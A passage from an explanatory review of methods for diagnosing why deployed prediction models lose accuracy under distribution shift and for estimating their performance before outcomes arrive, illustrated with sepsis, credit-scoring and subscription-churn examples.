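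The answer depends on the order of the steps. Applying the second hospital's error rates to the first hospital's mix gives 0.8 × 12% + 0.2 × 40% = 17.6%. In this order, outcome shift accounts for 3.6 points and the changed mix for 8.4. The two orders give different results because the error rate rose by 10 points among older patients and only 2 among younger ones, so the rise adds more to the overall error rate when more of the patients are older. Neither order is wrong, so a vendor could truthfully attribute 70% of the drop to the change in patient mix, while the hospital could truthfully attribute only half of it to that change.

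### Patients with no counterpart

Like reweighting, the split requires the two populations to overlap. If the second hospital treats patients over 95 and the first never did, R_old doesn't exist for them. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, show that the usual measure of outcome shift is then arbitrary, and no amount of data can determine it. They propose matching the two populations so that each new case is paired mostly with similar old ones, then averaging the difference in outcomes within pairs. This always gives a definite number, but it doesn't isolate a change in medicine. If the method pairs patients over 95 with 85-year-olds, it counts the ordinary effect of age as outcome shift.

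Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, instead compare the two relations only on a shared population, made up of the kinds of case that are common in both datasets. If p(x) and q(x) are how common an input is in the old and new data, its share of this population is proportional to

p(x) q(x) / (p(x) + q(x)).

In the age example, 68% of the shared population is under 65. The shared population's error rate is 16.3% using the first hospital's rates and 20.9% using the second's. The 12-point increase in error divides into about 2.3 points for moving from the first hospital's mix to the shared one, 4.5 for outcome shift, and 5.1 for moving from the shared mix to the second hospital's. Patients over 95 would have no weight in the shared population, so their errors would affect only the 5.1 points.

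The examiner estimates the split by training a classifier to tell old cases from new ones, as in importance weighting. With equal numbers of both, each old case gets a weight equal to its estimated chance of being new, and each new case gets a weight equal to its estimated chance of being old. No weight can exceed 1 before rescaling, whereas ordinary importance weighting would give a weight of 99 to an old case that the classifier rated 99% likely to be new. Cai and colleagues found that other reasonable definitions of the shared population gave similar conclusions. The method works only for measures that average a loss over individual cases, which rules out AUROC.

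The researchers tested the method on a model that predicts whether people have a job. The model was trained on census data from West Virginia, and its accuracy fell from 70% there to 61% in Maryland. The method attributed 6.3 points of the drop to outcome shift, with a standard error of about 1, and roughly 2 points to the changed population. The researchers knew the reason because they had deliberately left education out of the inputs. People in Maryland tend to be more educated, and education affects employment. A new model trained with education included was 70% accurate in Maryland.

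Outcome shift can occur because the populations differ in something nobody recorded. If 70-year-olds at the second hospital are frailer, and frailty isn't in the chart, patients with identical charts will have different outcomes even if medicine works the same way at both hospitals. Recording frailty would turn some of the outcome shift into covariate shift.

How much of a performance drop is attributed to covariate shift or outcome shift also depends on how the model represents its inputs. Cai and colleagues compared two networks that classify satellite images, both of which lost about 7 points of accuracy on newer images. They described the images by each network's own internal features, which requires more than outside access. Almost all of one network's loss then came from covariate shift, while 5.3 points of the other's came from outcome shift. The second network had been trained to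 make its features look alike in old and new images, which reduced the covariate shift without making the network more accurate on the newer ones.

### Using a causal graph

*Why did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2022) divides a drop among more than two causes. The method starts from a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects, such as from age to blood pressure. It treats a change in any variable's distribution, given its direct causes, as a possible cause of the drop. It uses reweighting to estimate the model's performance under every combination of these changes, then calculates each change's Shapley value, which is its average effect over all the orders in which the changes could be made. The age example has only two orders, so the changed mix accounts for (6 + 8.4) / 2 = 7.2 points of the drop and outcome shift accounts for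 (3.6 + 6) / 2 = 4.8.

Averaging gives each cause a single figure, and these figures always add up to the total drop. But averaging is a convention for dividing the overlap between causes, so it doesn't show that 7.2 is the true figure. The method also assumes that the graph is correct and includes every relevant variable, that the parts can change independently, and that the old data cover the kinds of cases in the new data.

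The explanation for a performance drop can depend on which variables cause which. Zhang and colleagues describe two systems in which the same model's performance drops by exactly the same amount. In one, the outcome affects the input, and a change in the outcome's average accounts for the whole drop. In the other, the input affects the outcome, and a change in the input's average accounts for the whole drop. Data alone generally can't reveal the causal direction, so someone has to know it already. This is difficult for sepsis because age affects the risk of sepsis while sepsis affects lactate, and both age and lactate are inputs.

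In their main medical example, a model trained at four hospitals in the American Midwest predicted deaths in intensive care for 250 patients in the South. The researchers had removed many older patients from the Midwestern data to create a known shift. The model's Brier score, the average squared difference between predicted risk and outcome, was worse by 0.0366 in the South, and the method attributed 0.0108 of this gap to age. Retraining with more older patients reduced the gap by 37%, reasonably close to the 30% attributed to age. This is encouraging, though nobody knows the true share, and the graph came from earlier work that had partly inferred it from the same database.

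Few hospitals could draw a complete graph of the variables behind a vendor's score. *ShapShift* (2026) describes a later method that only needs the inputs divided into two sets, one of which depends on the other. This division is much easier to supply, but the resulting explanation is less detailed.

### SHIFT: which patients, and which variables

A model's average performance can drop only slightly even if it drops a lot for some patients. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) introduces SHIFT, a set of hypothesis tests that look for affected subgroups and then for variables that might explain the drop. The examiner first sets a minimum subgroup size, ε, and a tolerance, τ, which is the largest drop they would ignore. With ε at 5% and τ at 2 points, SHIFT looks for drops of more than 2 points in groups that make up at least 5% of both datasets.

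The first stage asks where the model got worse. It applies the two-part split within each subgroup A and tests two null hypotheses, the claims that a test tries to refute:

- Covariate shift: E_new[R_old | A] − E_old[R_old | A] ≤ τ for every large enough subgroup A.
- Outcome shift: E_new[R_new − R_old | A] ≤ τ for every large enough subgroup A.

Checking every subgroup would be impossible, so SHIFT uses part of the data to find the patients who seem to have been harmed most, and the rest to test whether the harm to that group is real. As with confirming a subgroup, the data used to choose the group are not reused as evidence of harm. Rejecting the null hypothesis for one kind of shift means that at least one subgroup has suffered an unacceptable drop in performance from that kind of shift.

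The second stage asks which variables could explain it. For outcome shift, a candidate explanation might be that a patient's new risk depends only on their old risk and their lactate level. Let R_s be the expected loss if this were true. The null hypothesis is that

E_new[R_new − R_s | A] ≤ τ for every large enough subgroup A,

or in other words that lactate explains the extra errors to within the tolerance. For covariate shift, a candidate is that only the distribution of certain variables changed, and everything else followed from them as before.

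In this stage the null hypothesis is that the explanation is good enough. Rejecting it rules the explanation out, but an explanation may survive only because there were too few patients to refute it. Singh and colleagues therefore only flag the surviving variables for a person to investigate. A high p-value does not measure how likely an explanation is to be true. If the true explanation is among the candidates, a test at the 5% level will flag it about 95% of the time in large samples, but it may also flag several false ones. In one of their simulations, the tests tended to flag more sets of variables than necessary.

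The first stage can also miss a real drop in performance. In a simulation where the outcomes changed for about 8% of cases, SHIFT detected the change in 56% of trials, compared with 26% for the next best method. Singh and colleagues recommend setting ε so that the smallest subgroup contains at least 100 cases. A hospital with 1,000 patients therefore can't look for subgroups smaller than 10% of its patients.

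They tried SHIFT on two real transfers:

| | Public health insurance | Readmission after heart failure |
|---|---|---|
| Old data | 3,166 people in Nebraska | 7,468 records from an academic hospital |
| New data | 12,000 people in Louisiana | 6,515 records from a safety-net hospital |
| Inputs | 34 | 27 |
| Tolerance and minimum size | 5 points, 5% | 2 points, 5% |
| Average drop in accuracy | 13.7 points | 6.1 points |
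| Example of an affected subgroup | 50.6% of the new data, down 19.4 points | 41.8% of the new data, down 15.4 points |
| Flagged for both kinds of shift | Demographic variables | Number of emergency department visits |

In the insurance study, SHIFT found both covariate shift and outcome shift. The share of people with public insurance was 20% in Nebraska and 40% in Louisiana, which may have contributed to both. Singh and colleagues then fitted a small correction that took the original model's prediction and the demographic variables as inputs, and applied it only to the affected subgroup. This raised the AUROC in Louisiana from 0.69 to 0.75, compared with 0.73 for a model retrained on everybody. The difference between 0.75 and 0.73 is within the margin of error. The correction is still useful to someone with a frozen model because it leaves the original unchanged, but fitting it took 2,000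 local records with outcomes.

When one variable explains both covariate shift and outcome shift, its definition may have changed. In the readmission study, the researchers checked how each hospital's data had been extracted and found that the two had counted emergency visits differently. Once they corrected the count, the test for covariate shift was no longer significant. They don't report how much accuracy recovered, or whether the outcome shift also disappeared. Some of the drop may still be due to patients' reasons for visiting the emergency department, which could plausibly differ at safety-net hospitals because they treat patients whether or not they can pay.

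### SGShift: a small correction to the old model

Lyu, Turcan and Wilder (2026), in *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution*, study outcome shift alone. Their method, SGShift, leaves the old model fixed and looks for the smallest correction that makes it fit the new outcomes. For a risk score, the basic version is

log-odds of the outcome = log-odds of the model's score + δ₁x₁ + δ₂x₂ + … ,

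where the x's are inputs on a standard scale. The fitting procedure penalises the total size of the δ's, so most of them become exactly zero. If the δ for lactate is −0.5, then a patient whose lactate is one standard deviation above average has only 61% of the odds of sepsis that the model implies. The hospital would conclude that high lactate is a weaker warning sign than it used to be.

SGShift suits a hospital using a vendor's model, because the basic version needs only the model's scores and newly labelled cases. SHIFT also needs old cases with outcomes, which the vendor may not share. But SGShift assumes that the model was right to begin with and that a simple formula with a few variables can describe the change. If the vendor's model always overstated the importance of lactate, the correction for that error will look like a shift. A second version uses old labelled data to separate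 long-standing errors from new ones. A third adds synthetic inputs called knockoffs, which are correlated with one another like the real inputs but add no information about the outcome beyond what the real inputs provide. This version keeps a real input only if that input is clearly more useful than its knockoff, which limits the share of false findings.

To test SGShift, Lyu and colleagues planted changes in three medical datasets and measured how well it and three simpler methods ranked the altered inputs above the others. When few inputs had changed, SGShift with knockoffs had an average AUROC of 0.86 to 0.99, depending on the data and models, compared with 0.64 to 0.83 for the simpler methods. When most inputs had changed, it still reached 0.82 to 0.95. On one dataset, 100 new cases were enough to find over half of the altered inputs. However, the planted changes altered the outcome's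 odds through chosen inputs, which is close to the kind of change SGShift assumes, and real changes may not fit that assumption as well.

The method's top finding on COVID-19 records from before and after the Omicron variant was that respiratory failure had become a weaker predictor of hospital admission. This fits other evidence that Omicron affects the lungs less than earlier variants. The method also selected "primary diagnosis" and "insurance claims". Lyu and colleagues suggest that illnesses outside the lungs had come to matter more, but the selection of these two inputs could equally reflect a change in record-keeping.

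Lyu and colleagues also examined 87 cases in which a model of people's incomes did worse in another US state. In all 87, a correction using fewer than half of the inputs recovered 90% of the lost performance. A short correction therefore often works, but its inputs aren't necessarily the ones whose meaning changed, because when two inputs are closely related, either may serve in the correction. The researchers themselves say that SGShift isn't designed to identify direct causal mechanisms.

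### Calling the remainder model failure

Banks face the same problem when a credit score gets worse at separating good borrowers from bad ones. *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration* (Wang, 2026) proposes a fixed sequence of checks. KS, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, is the largest gap between the cumulative score distributions of the two groups. For the sepsis model with three scores, the largest gap is at the 20% threshold, where the model flags 80% of patients with sepsis and 24% of the others, so KS is about 56%.

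The first step is to check whether the drop is real. Wang resamples both datasets many times to get a confidence interval for the percentage change in KS, and continues only if the whole interval shows a fall larger than a set limit, such as 20%. The other methods could use a similar check. If a hospital's model caught 80 of 100 sepsis cases last year and 72 of 100 this year, the 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of 20 percentage points to a rise of 4, so the drop may be due to chance.

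The second check tests for changes in the mix of loan products and sales channels. It removes those that appear in only one period, then reweights the rest of the old data to match the new proportions. This is also covariate shift, but it makes sense to handle it separately because the bank decides what to sell. If the remaining drop is within the limit, the investigation stops. Otherwise, the third check reweights the old data again to match the new data on borrowers' other characteristics. If the drop still exceeds the limit, Wang treats this as evidence that the model itself has deteriorated and suggests responses ranging from recalibration to complete redevelopment.

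Simulations of the first three steps mostly gave the intended answers. When two products swapped shares from 70:30 to 30:70, KS fell from 59.8% to 45.8%, but only a 1.5% fall remained after reweighting. When a high-risk group grew from 35% to 75% of borrowers, KS fell from 51.3% to 21.5%, and reweighting the old data predicted 20.7%. In a third simulation, the inputs didn't change but the scores separated the two groups less well. KS fell from 74.6% to 27.3% while the reweighted figure was 75.4%, so the procedure correctly ruled out covariate shift.

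In the third simulation, the classifier that tells old cases from new had an AUROC of 0.644, although the inputs came from the same distribution and the score should have been 0.5. Wang describes 0.644 as close to uninformative, but a bank that saw it in practice could easily conclude that its borrowers had changed. One possible cause of the high score is testing the classifier on its training data, which a bank could avoid by keeping some data back.

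"Model deterioration" is a poor name for the remaining drop in performance, because a frozen model doesn't change. The remainder includes every cause that the earlier checks didn't remove, including a real change in who defaults, an unrecorded difference between borrowers, a new definition of default, and errors in the weights. Wang lists a changed relation between inputs and outcome among the possible sources, but still treats the whole remainder as a problem with the model. "Unexplained" would be more accurate, and a bank would be less likely to go straight to an expensive redevelopment.

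The stopping rule can also hide a problem. Suppose KS falls from 60% to 45%, and reweighting for composition lowers the old figure only to 56%. The remaining fall from 56% to 45% is a relative drop of 19.6%, within the 20% limit, so the investigation would stop with 11 of the 15 percentage points unexplained. A bank using the framework should report the size of the remainder even when it stops early. It should also update the paperwork, since Wang designed the steps around the superseded SR 11-7.

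### Matching the response to the cause

Someone who can't retrain the model can still respond to most of these findings:

| Likely cause | Response without retraining |
|---|---|
| More patients of a kind the model always misjudged | Add a second check for them, or set them a separate threshold |
| Patients who were rare or absent in the old data | Restrict use until there are enough outcomes to measure performance |
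| Same charts, different risks, but the scores still rank patients well | Recalibrate the scores or move the threshold |
| A few inputs have changed their meaning for the outcome | Add a small local correction to the score, and test it on new cases |
| An input arrives in a different form | Repair the data feed |
| The outcome is recorded differently | Correct the evaluation and leave the model alone |
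| The scores no longer rank patients, for no known reason | Stop using the score for those patients |

Recalibration usually needs much less data than retraining. A common form is

new log-odds = a + b × old log-odds,

which has only two numbers to estimate. As long as b is positive, patients stay in the same order, so recalibration can't rescue a score that has stopped distinguishing sick patients from healthy ones. Moving the threshold is simpler still. In the earlier example of an update that halved every score, lowering the alert level to 10% would restore the old alerts, but any doctor who read the score as a risk would still be misled.

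If the way data is recorded has changed but the patients have not, repairing the data feed is often the easiest response. In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) try to distinguish changes in recording from changes in patients and estimate how much performance a repair would regain.

None of these methods proves a cause. They show which changes in the data would be enough to produce the drop, but different events can cause the same changes. When a new ward brings both older patients and new monitors, the figures may fit either explanation. The hospital can learn more by changing one thing at a time. It could attach both brands of monitor to the same patients for a week, or convert the new readings to the old format and run the stored charts through the model again. If the errors disappear, the monitor was probably responsible.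 If they remain, the hospital has ruled out one explanation before paying for a new model.

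## Estimating performance before outcomes are known

Explaining a drop in performance requires outcomes from both periods, and the newer ones may not be available yet. A hospital learns within days which patients developed sepsis, but a bank may wait months to learn that a borrower has defaulted. Leest and colleagues add that fraud may be discovered only after an investigation, a customer's report or a disputed payment, and that a company can confirm churn (the loss of a customer) only after a period of inactivity. Some outcomes are never known, such as whether an applicant the bank turned down would have defaulted.

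The first outcomes to arrive can also be misleading. Of the loans a bank made last month, only those that borrowers repaid or defaulted on unusually early have a final outcome, and these loans may not resemble the rest.

### What a drift alarm detects

While they wait for outcomes, many organisations monitor the inputs. Drift-detection software compares each input's recent values with its reference values and raises an alarm if they differ by more than chance would explain. One common method again uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, here to compare an input's values in two periods. With 1,000 cases in each period, a gap of about 6 percentage points is significant at the 5% level. With 100,000 cases in each, 0.6 points is enough, so a large organisation gets alarms about changes too small to matter. As with subgroups, testing many inputs also causes false alarms. Testing 100 inputs weekly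 at the 5% level produces about five a week.

A genuine alarm shows that the inputs have changed, but the predictions may have become worse, improved or stayed equally accurate. In the earlier example, the model errs on 10% of patients under 65 and 30% of older ones. If the share of younger patients rises from 80% to 90%, the alarm goes off even though the error rate falls from 14% to 12%. Conversely, an outcome shift can make a model much less accurate without changing the inputs or setting off an alarm.

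Some software prioritizes drift in the inputs that the model relies on most. Decker, Thon and colleagues point out in *Explanatory Model Monitoring to Understand the Effects of Feature Shifts on Performance* (2024) that this can still mislead, because a model may be robust to the change that occurred. For example, if a model only uses whether lactate is above 4, a rise in typical values from 1 to 2 makes no difference to its predictions.

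Dolin and colleagues therefore recommend separate tests for whether the data have changed and whether performance has dropped by more than a set tolerance, as in SHIFT. The second test needs recent outcomes, which are often scarce. Regular checks of either kind seem rare in medicine. Dolin and colleagues cite a review in which only 9% of AI health tools registered with the FDA had a plan for surveillance after deployment.

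### Using the model's own confidence

Several methods estimate performance without recent outcomes, using reference data with outcomes and deployment data without them. The simplest uses the model's confidence, which is the probability it gives to the class it predicts. If a model gives a patient a 20% risk of sepsis, it predicts "no sepsis" with a confidence of 80%. The estimated accuracy is the average confidence over the n deployment cases:

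estimated accuracy = (1/n) Σ c(xᵢ), where c(x) is the confidence on case x.

This estimate is correct if the model's confidence is well calibrated. Neural networks are usually overconfident, so examiners first recalibrate them on the reference data. A common method is temperature scaling, which divides the network's raw class scores (logits) by a constant before converting them to probabilities. The estimate then depends on the calibration still holding in the deployment data.

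Calibrated risks can also help estimate sensitivity, which is more useful than accuracy when few patients fall ill. In the hospital's table of 1,000 patients, the observed frequencies of sepsis for the three scores were 40%, 20% and 2.9%. Suppose the next 1,000 patients include 50 with the top score, 100 with the middle one and 850 with the lowest. We would then expect 20 + 20 + 24 = 64 sepsis cases. The alert covers the top two groups and would catch 40 of the 64 cases, so the estimated sensitivity is about 62%, down from 80%.

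Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, introduced a method called average thresholded confidence. The examiner first finds a cut-off t such that

share of reference cases with confidence above t = accuracy on the reference data.

The estimated accuracy is then the share of deployment cases with confidence above the same t. Here is an example with ten cases in each dataset:

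| | Confidence, from highest to lowest | Mean | Cases above 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference data, 8 of 10 correct | 0.98, 0.95, 0.92, 0.87, 0.84, 0.80, 0.76, 0.73, 0.62, 0.53 | 80% | 8 |
| Deployment data, outcomes unknown | 0.96, 0.91, 0.86, 0.82, 0.78, 0.74, 0.61, 0.59, 0.56, 0.52 | 73.5% | 6 |

The model is right on eight of the ten reference cases, so the cut-off must have eight cases above it, and 0.70 works. Six of the ten deployment cases are above 0.70, so the estimated accuracy is 60%. Mean confidence gives an estimate of 73.5% for the same ten cases, although both methods match the true accuracy on the reference data.

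The eight reference cases above the cut-off don't have to be the eight that the model got right. If the model got one of them wrong and one of the two below right, the cut-off's two mistakes cancel. The method relies on such mistakes also cancelling in the deployment data.

Garg and colleagues tested the estimators on image and text classifiers whose true accuracy they knew. They added blur, noise and similar damage to CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. After calibration, the average error in the estimated accuracy was 11.9 percentage points for mean confidence and 4.3 for thresholded confidence. Thresholded confidence did worse on kinds of case that weren't in the training data. On one set of animal photographs, its average error was 4.0 points for kinds of animal in the training data and 14.5 points for new kinds. A hospital that opens a ward for a new kind of patient also introduces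 cases of a kind that wasn't in the training data.

In one simple setting, a model uses two clues, one reliable and one that merely tends to accompany the outcome. If only the strength of the second clue's link to the outcome changes, thresholded confidence provably gives the right accuracy in large samples. But the estimate can be too high if the reliable clue no longer takes its most extreme values.

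### Agreement between models

Another estimator uses two models trained on the same data from different random starting points. The estimated error rate is the share of deployment cases on which their predictions differ. This works if the models' errors are varied enough, but it misses mistakes that both models make, as Lockfisch and colleagues found with medical images. A hospital with a vendor's model usually can't use this method because it can't train the second model.

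Comparing the vendor's model with any other model can still give a minimum for their combined error rate. When two models disagree about whether a patient has sepsis, exactly one of them is wrong. If they disagree on 12% of patients, their error rates must add up to at least 12%, so at least one model errs on 6% or more. This holds under any kind of shift, but it doesn't show which model is worse or set an upper limit on either error rate.

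### Matching by optimal transport

Decker and colleagues use optimal transport, the calculation behind the Wasserstein distance, to match each deployment case with the reference case it most plausibly corresponds to, minimizing the total squared distance between matched cases. The examiner then compares the model's prediction for each deployment case with the known outcome of its matched reference case.

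Suppose the reference data contain a healthy patient with a lactate of 1 and a septic patient with a lactate of 4, and the deployment data contain values of 2 and 5. If 2 is matched with 1 and 5 with 4, the squared differences add up to 1² + 1² = 2. The opposite matching gives 2² + 4² = 20. The method uses the matching with the smaller total, so it treats the patient at 2 as healthy and the patient at 5 as septic. If the model raises an alert at 2 or more, the method estimates that one of its two predictions is wrong. This estimate is correct if the values rose only because a new machine reads one unit too high. If the patients' lactate has really risen, the patient at 2 may be sicker than the matched reference patient, and treating them as healthy may be wrong.

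The matches can also suggest which input is hurting performance. Decker and colleagues replace subsets of a case's inputs with the matched values and measure how the estimated loss changes. They then divide the total change among the inputs using Shapley values, the averaging method that Zhang and colleagues applied to causal graphs.

Other estimators apply optimal transport to the predictions instead of the inputs. They address a problem that *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (Deng, Tu and colleagues, 2025) describes, which is that a model under distribution shift can remain confident while putting nearly every case into a few classes. Suppose a model puts seven of ten cases in class A and three in class B, each with 90% confidence, but the estimator assumes the classes are equally common. It then has to move two cases from A to B. Each case that stays in its predicted class counts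 as 0.1 errors and each case that moves counts as 0.9, so the estimated error rate is (8 × 0.1 + 2 × 0.9) / 10 = 26%. Mean confidence would give 10%. The higher figure is an improvement only if the assumed class shares are right. If seven in ten new cases really belong to class A, the method overestimates the error rate.

### Help from a foundation model

All of these estimators except agreement rely on a single model's outputs, which may become unreliable just when the data shift. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) adds a second opinion from a foundation model, a large model trained on very broad data. Their method, FRAP, has four steps:

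1. CLIP, the model trained on images and captions, classifies each deployment image.
2. Because CLIP's raw probabilities are nearly equal for all classes, FRAP rescales them to resemble those of the model under test as closely as possible.
3. It averages the two models' probabilities for each image, giving more weight to the more confident model.
4. It scores how well the tested model's probabilities match this average, then applies a cut-off to the score in the same way as thresholded confidence.

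Li, Zhao and colleagues compared the main estimators on 18 groups of shifted images:

| Estimator | Average error in estimated accuracy, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Agreement between two models | 14.87 |
| Mean confidence | 12.30 |
| Thresholded confidence | 8.45 |
| Optimal transport on predictions, with a cut-off | 6.72 |
| FRAP with CLIP | 6.53 |

FRAP's lead over optimal transport is tiny, and FRAP did best on only six of the 18 groups. On handwritten digits its error was 12.42 points, compared with 1.97 for mean confidence. With SigLIP, another foundation model, its average error was 7.32.

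When the researchers replaced CLIP's predictions with random numbers, FRAP's average error rose to 8.10, close to that of thresholded confidence. This makes sense because random numbers add no information to the tested model's own confidence. FRAP should therefore help most where the foundation model performs well on the subject. The results on ordinary photographs, a favourable case, don't show whether FRAP would work on sepsis records.

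### Why no estimator works for every shift

Imagine two worlds in which the hospital uses the sepsis model on 1,000 new patients. The patients' charts, the model's scores and the hospital's old records are the same in both.

| | Patients | Develop sepsis in world A | Develop sepsis in world B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 300 | 80 | 20 |
| No alert | 700 | 20 | 80 |
| Sensitivity | | 80% | 20% |

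World A resembles the past. In world B, doctors now treat patients with the usual warning signs early enough to prevent most sepsis, while a new infection causes sepsis in patients without those signs. The true figure is 80% in world A and 20% in world B, but an estimator receives the same data in both, so it must give the same answer. An estimate of 80% would be 60 points too high in world B. An estimate of 50% would be 30 points off in both worlds, and no other estimate can guarantee a smaller error. Data on a million more patients wouldn't help, because their charts could also be identical in both worlds.

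Garg and colleagues prove the general result. Their proof for two classes goes as follows:

1. Let q(x) be how common input x is in the deployment data. Suppose that two sets of outcome probabilities, a(x) and b(x), both fit everything the examiner knows and assumes, but differ for some inputs that occur.
2. Take a model that predicts "no sepsis" where a(x) is greater than b(x), and "sepsis" where it is smaller.
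3. Where the model predicts "no sepsis", its error rate is a(x) in the first world and b(x) in the second. Where it predicts "sepsis", its error rates are 1 − a(x) and 1 − b(x). In both cases the error rate is higher in the first world, by |a(x) − b(x)|.
4. The model's overall error rate is therefore higher in the first world by Σ q(x) |a(x) − b(x)|, which is more than zero, even though all the available information is the same.

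Conversely, if the assumptions leave only one possible set of outcome probabilities, the examiner can calculate any model's error rate from them. So a method that works for any model has to determine the true outcome probabilities in the new population, and anyone who knew those could build the best possible model for that population.

Even if the shift is known to be either label shift or covariate shift, the performance estimate depends on which one it is. Suppose the hospital sees only whether there was an alert, and the number of alerts rises from 300 to 411 per 1,000 patients. Under label shift, the model still flags 80% of patients with sepsis and 24% of the others, which implies that 300 of the 1,000 now have sepsis and 58% of alerts are correct. Under covariate shift, an alert still means a 27% chance of sepsis, so only about 126 patients have it. Garg and colleagues give an example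 in which even the full distribution of inputs isn't enough to tell which shift occurred. Covariate shift can account for any change in the inputs within the range of the reference data, so inputs alone can't rule it out.

The practical question is which assumption is believable for a particular model. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2022), in *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift*, propose one that allows both the outcome and a few inputs to change. In their example, churn rises in some US states and falls in others, but customers who leave in a given state have the same other characteristics as before. Formally,

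p_new(other inputs | state, outcome) = p_old(other inputs | state, outcome).

The method searches for weights that depend only on the outcome and a few inputs, and that make the reference inputs match the deployment inputs. The solution is unique if the other inputs differ enough between the groups. Chen, Zaharia and Zou report up to 66% less estimation error than standard approaches on datasets with natural shifts. But if the other characteristics of departing customers have also changed, the estimate can be wrong, and it may be impossible to detect this from deployment data without outcomes.

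### MOVAL: a separate correction for each class

A model's confidence can be too high for some classes and too low for others. A skin-lesion model that saw many moles and few melanomas in training may be overconfident about moles and underconfident about melanomas. A single correction for both classes makes the two errors cancel in the reference data, but they no longer cancel if melanomas become more common.

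*Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) introduces MOVAL, a tool that fits a separate correction for each class. In the version based on thresholded confidence, MOVAL sets the cut-off for melanoma to match the model's accuracy on the reference images it called melanoma. MOVAL then averages the results of three estimators, some of which replace confidence with other measures of certainty. It can also estimate sensitivity, positive predictive value and AUROC.

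The researchers evaluated MOVAL in 6,572 test settings across six tasks, three in image classification and three in outlining organs or lesions in medical scans. They report a 43% reduction in estimation error for real-world classification. This appears to refer to skin lesions, where the average error in estimated accuracy fell from 6.9 to 3.9 points. That result is based on seven collections of images from other institutions, while the other 190 classification settings used small, artificially degraded photographs. Across all three classification tasks, the error fell by 36%.

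Class-wise calibration explains only part of the improvement. On the skin lesions, replacing confidence with a measure called energy reduced the error of ordinary thresholded confidence from 8.3 to 4.9 points, without any correction by class.

MOVAL was much less accurate for the metrics doctors care about most, such as sensitivity. Its sensitivity estimates were off by an average of 15.8 points across the classification tasks, compared with 19.4 for the best existing method. A hospital could not rely on it to tell whether sensitivity is 80% or 65%.

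The tool needs the model's logits, which a vendor may not provide. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues designed it for acquisition shifts, in which the scanner, imaging protocol or site changes but the patients are similar. They warn against relying on it when the patient population or the definition of the outcome has changed. If different measures of certainty give very different estimates, they suggest treating this as a sign of a more severe shift and recommend checking a small sample of cases with known outcomes.

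### Separating changed customers from broken data

The right estimator can depend on whether the people or the records have changed. Leest and colleagues demonstrate this with a model that predicts which users of a music streaming service will fail to renew their subscriptions. They measured its F1-score, which combines positive predictive value (PPV) and sensitivity:

F1 = 2 × PPV × sensitivity / (PPV + sensitivity).

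They created two changes that both made users seem less active. In one, the data contained more users who really did listen less. In the other, the software failed to join the table of users with the table of listening records, so half of the users appeared to have no activity. The table shows the average error in the estimated F1-score over 30 random draws:

| What changed | Assuming no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
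|---|---|---|---|
| Users listened less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| The join failed | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Importance weighting gives more weight to reference users with little activity. This works when users really listen less, but after a failed join, many users with zero recorded activity are still listening and likely to renew. Optimal transport on the inputs keeps the outcomes of the matched reference users, so it suits a recording fault but not a real loss of interest. When both changes occurred, assuming no change gave a better estimate than either method, perhaps because the two effects partly cancelled.

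Leest and colleagues propose using the data pipeline's own logs to work out what changed. These may record whether each join succeeded, how old a table was, and which version of the software computed a value. The method has four steps:

1. Compare the logs from the two periods to identify faults.
2. Recreate the faults in the reference data. If age is missing for 60% of current users, blank it out for the same share of reference users and fill the gaps with the default value that the pipeline uses.
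3. Reweight the reference users to match current ones on inputs that the faults haven't affected, such as country.
4. Run the model on the altered reference data and compare its predictions with the known outcomes, using the weights.

To estimate the benefit of repairing one fault, the examiner repeats the calculation with that fault left out:

repair gain = performance with the fault removed − performance with every fault present.

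Both calculations use the current population and leave all the other faults in place. A hospital could do the same with the lactate unit error by multiplying the lactate values in its old charts by nine and running the charts through the vendor's model. The hospital would need to query the model freely and have the old outcomes, but it wouldn't need access to the model's internals.

Leest and colleagues tested the method on 12 public datasets and on data about churn, trip durations and loan defaults. The populations really differed between the reference and deployment data, and the researchers added faults such as missing values, out-of-date tables and changed category codes. With missing values, the average errors in the estimated F1-score, in hundredths, were:

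| | 12 public datasets | Churn | Loan default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assuming no change | 4.81 | 11.21 | 2.90 |
| Importance weighting | 3.99 | 9.87 | 3.45 |
| Optimal transport | 12.22 | 15.71 | 4.22 |
| Recreating faults and reweighting | 2.63 | 6.84 | 3.39 |

The combined method usually did best, though not for the F1-score on loan defaults. Its accuracy estimates for the same loans were off by 1.46 points on average, compared with 6.71 for assuming that accuracy had not changed.

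Reweighting also improved estimates of how much a repair would gain. For missing values in the churn data, the average error in F1 was 0.0325 when assuming no gain, 0.0236 after recreating the fault in the old population, and 0.0155 after also reweighting that population to match the current one. The reweighted estimate was more accurate than the unweighted one for every dataset, type of fault and performance measure tested.

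The researchers then followed the churn model over 12 weeks with five faults, in a setting where outcomes took 37 days to arrive. Repairing the faults that set off the strongest alarms would have been a poor strategy. In week 6, the join that supplied user profiles failed for many users, but repairing it would have improved performance only slightly. Correcting a changed list of payment types would have helped more. In week 9, the most valuable repair by far was to correct the units of money. The full method identified this repair but underestimated the gain, while the version without reweighting predicted slight harm. In week 12, updating an out-of-date activity table would have lowered the F1-score, because the loss in sensitivity would have outweighed the gain in positive predictive value.

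The method also missed a sharp drop in performance in week 8, when the churn rate nearly doubled. The drop occurred even without the added faults. Its cause is unknown, but if customers had begun leaving for different reasons, the change would not appear in a fault log.

These tests were more favourable than real use would be, because the faults were simulated and the main experiments assumed that the examiner had identified them all. When four faults occurred together, the method's estimates improved with each additional fault identified. Leest and colleagues did not test the effect of identifying the wrong fault. A hospital may also lack access to the logs of a vendor's pipeline.

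### When a few fresh outcomes are worth more

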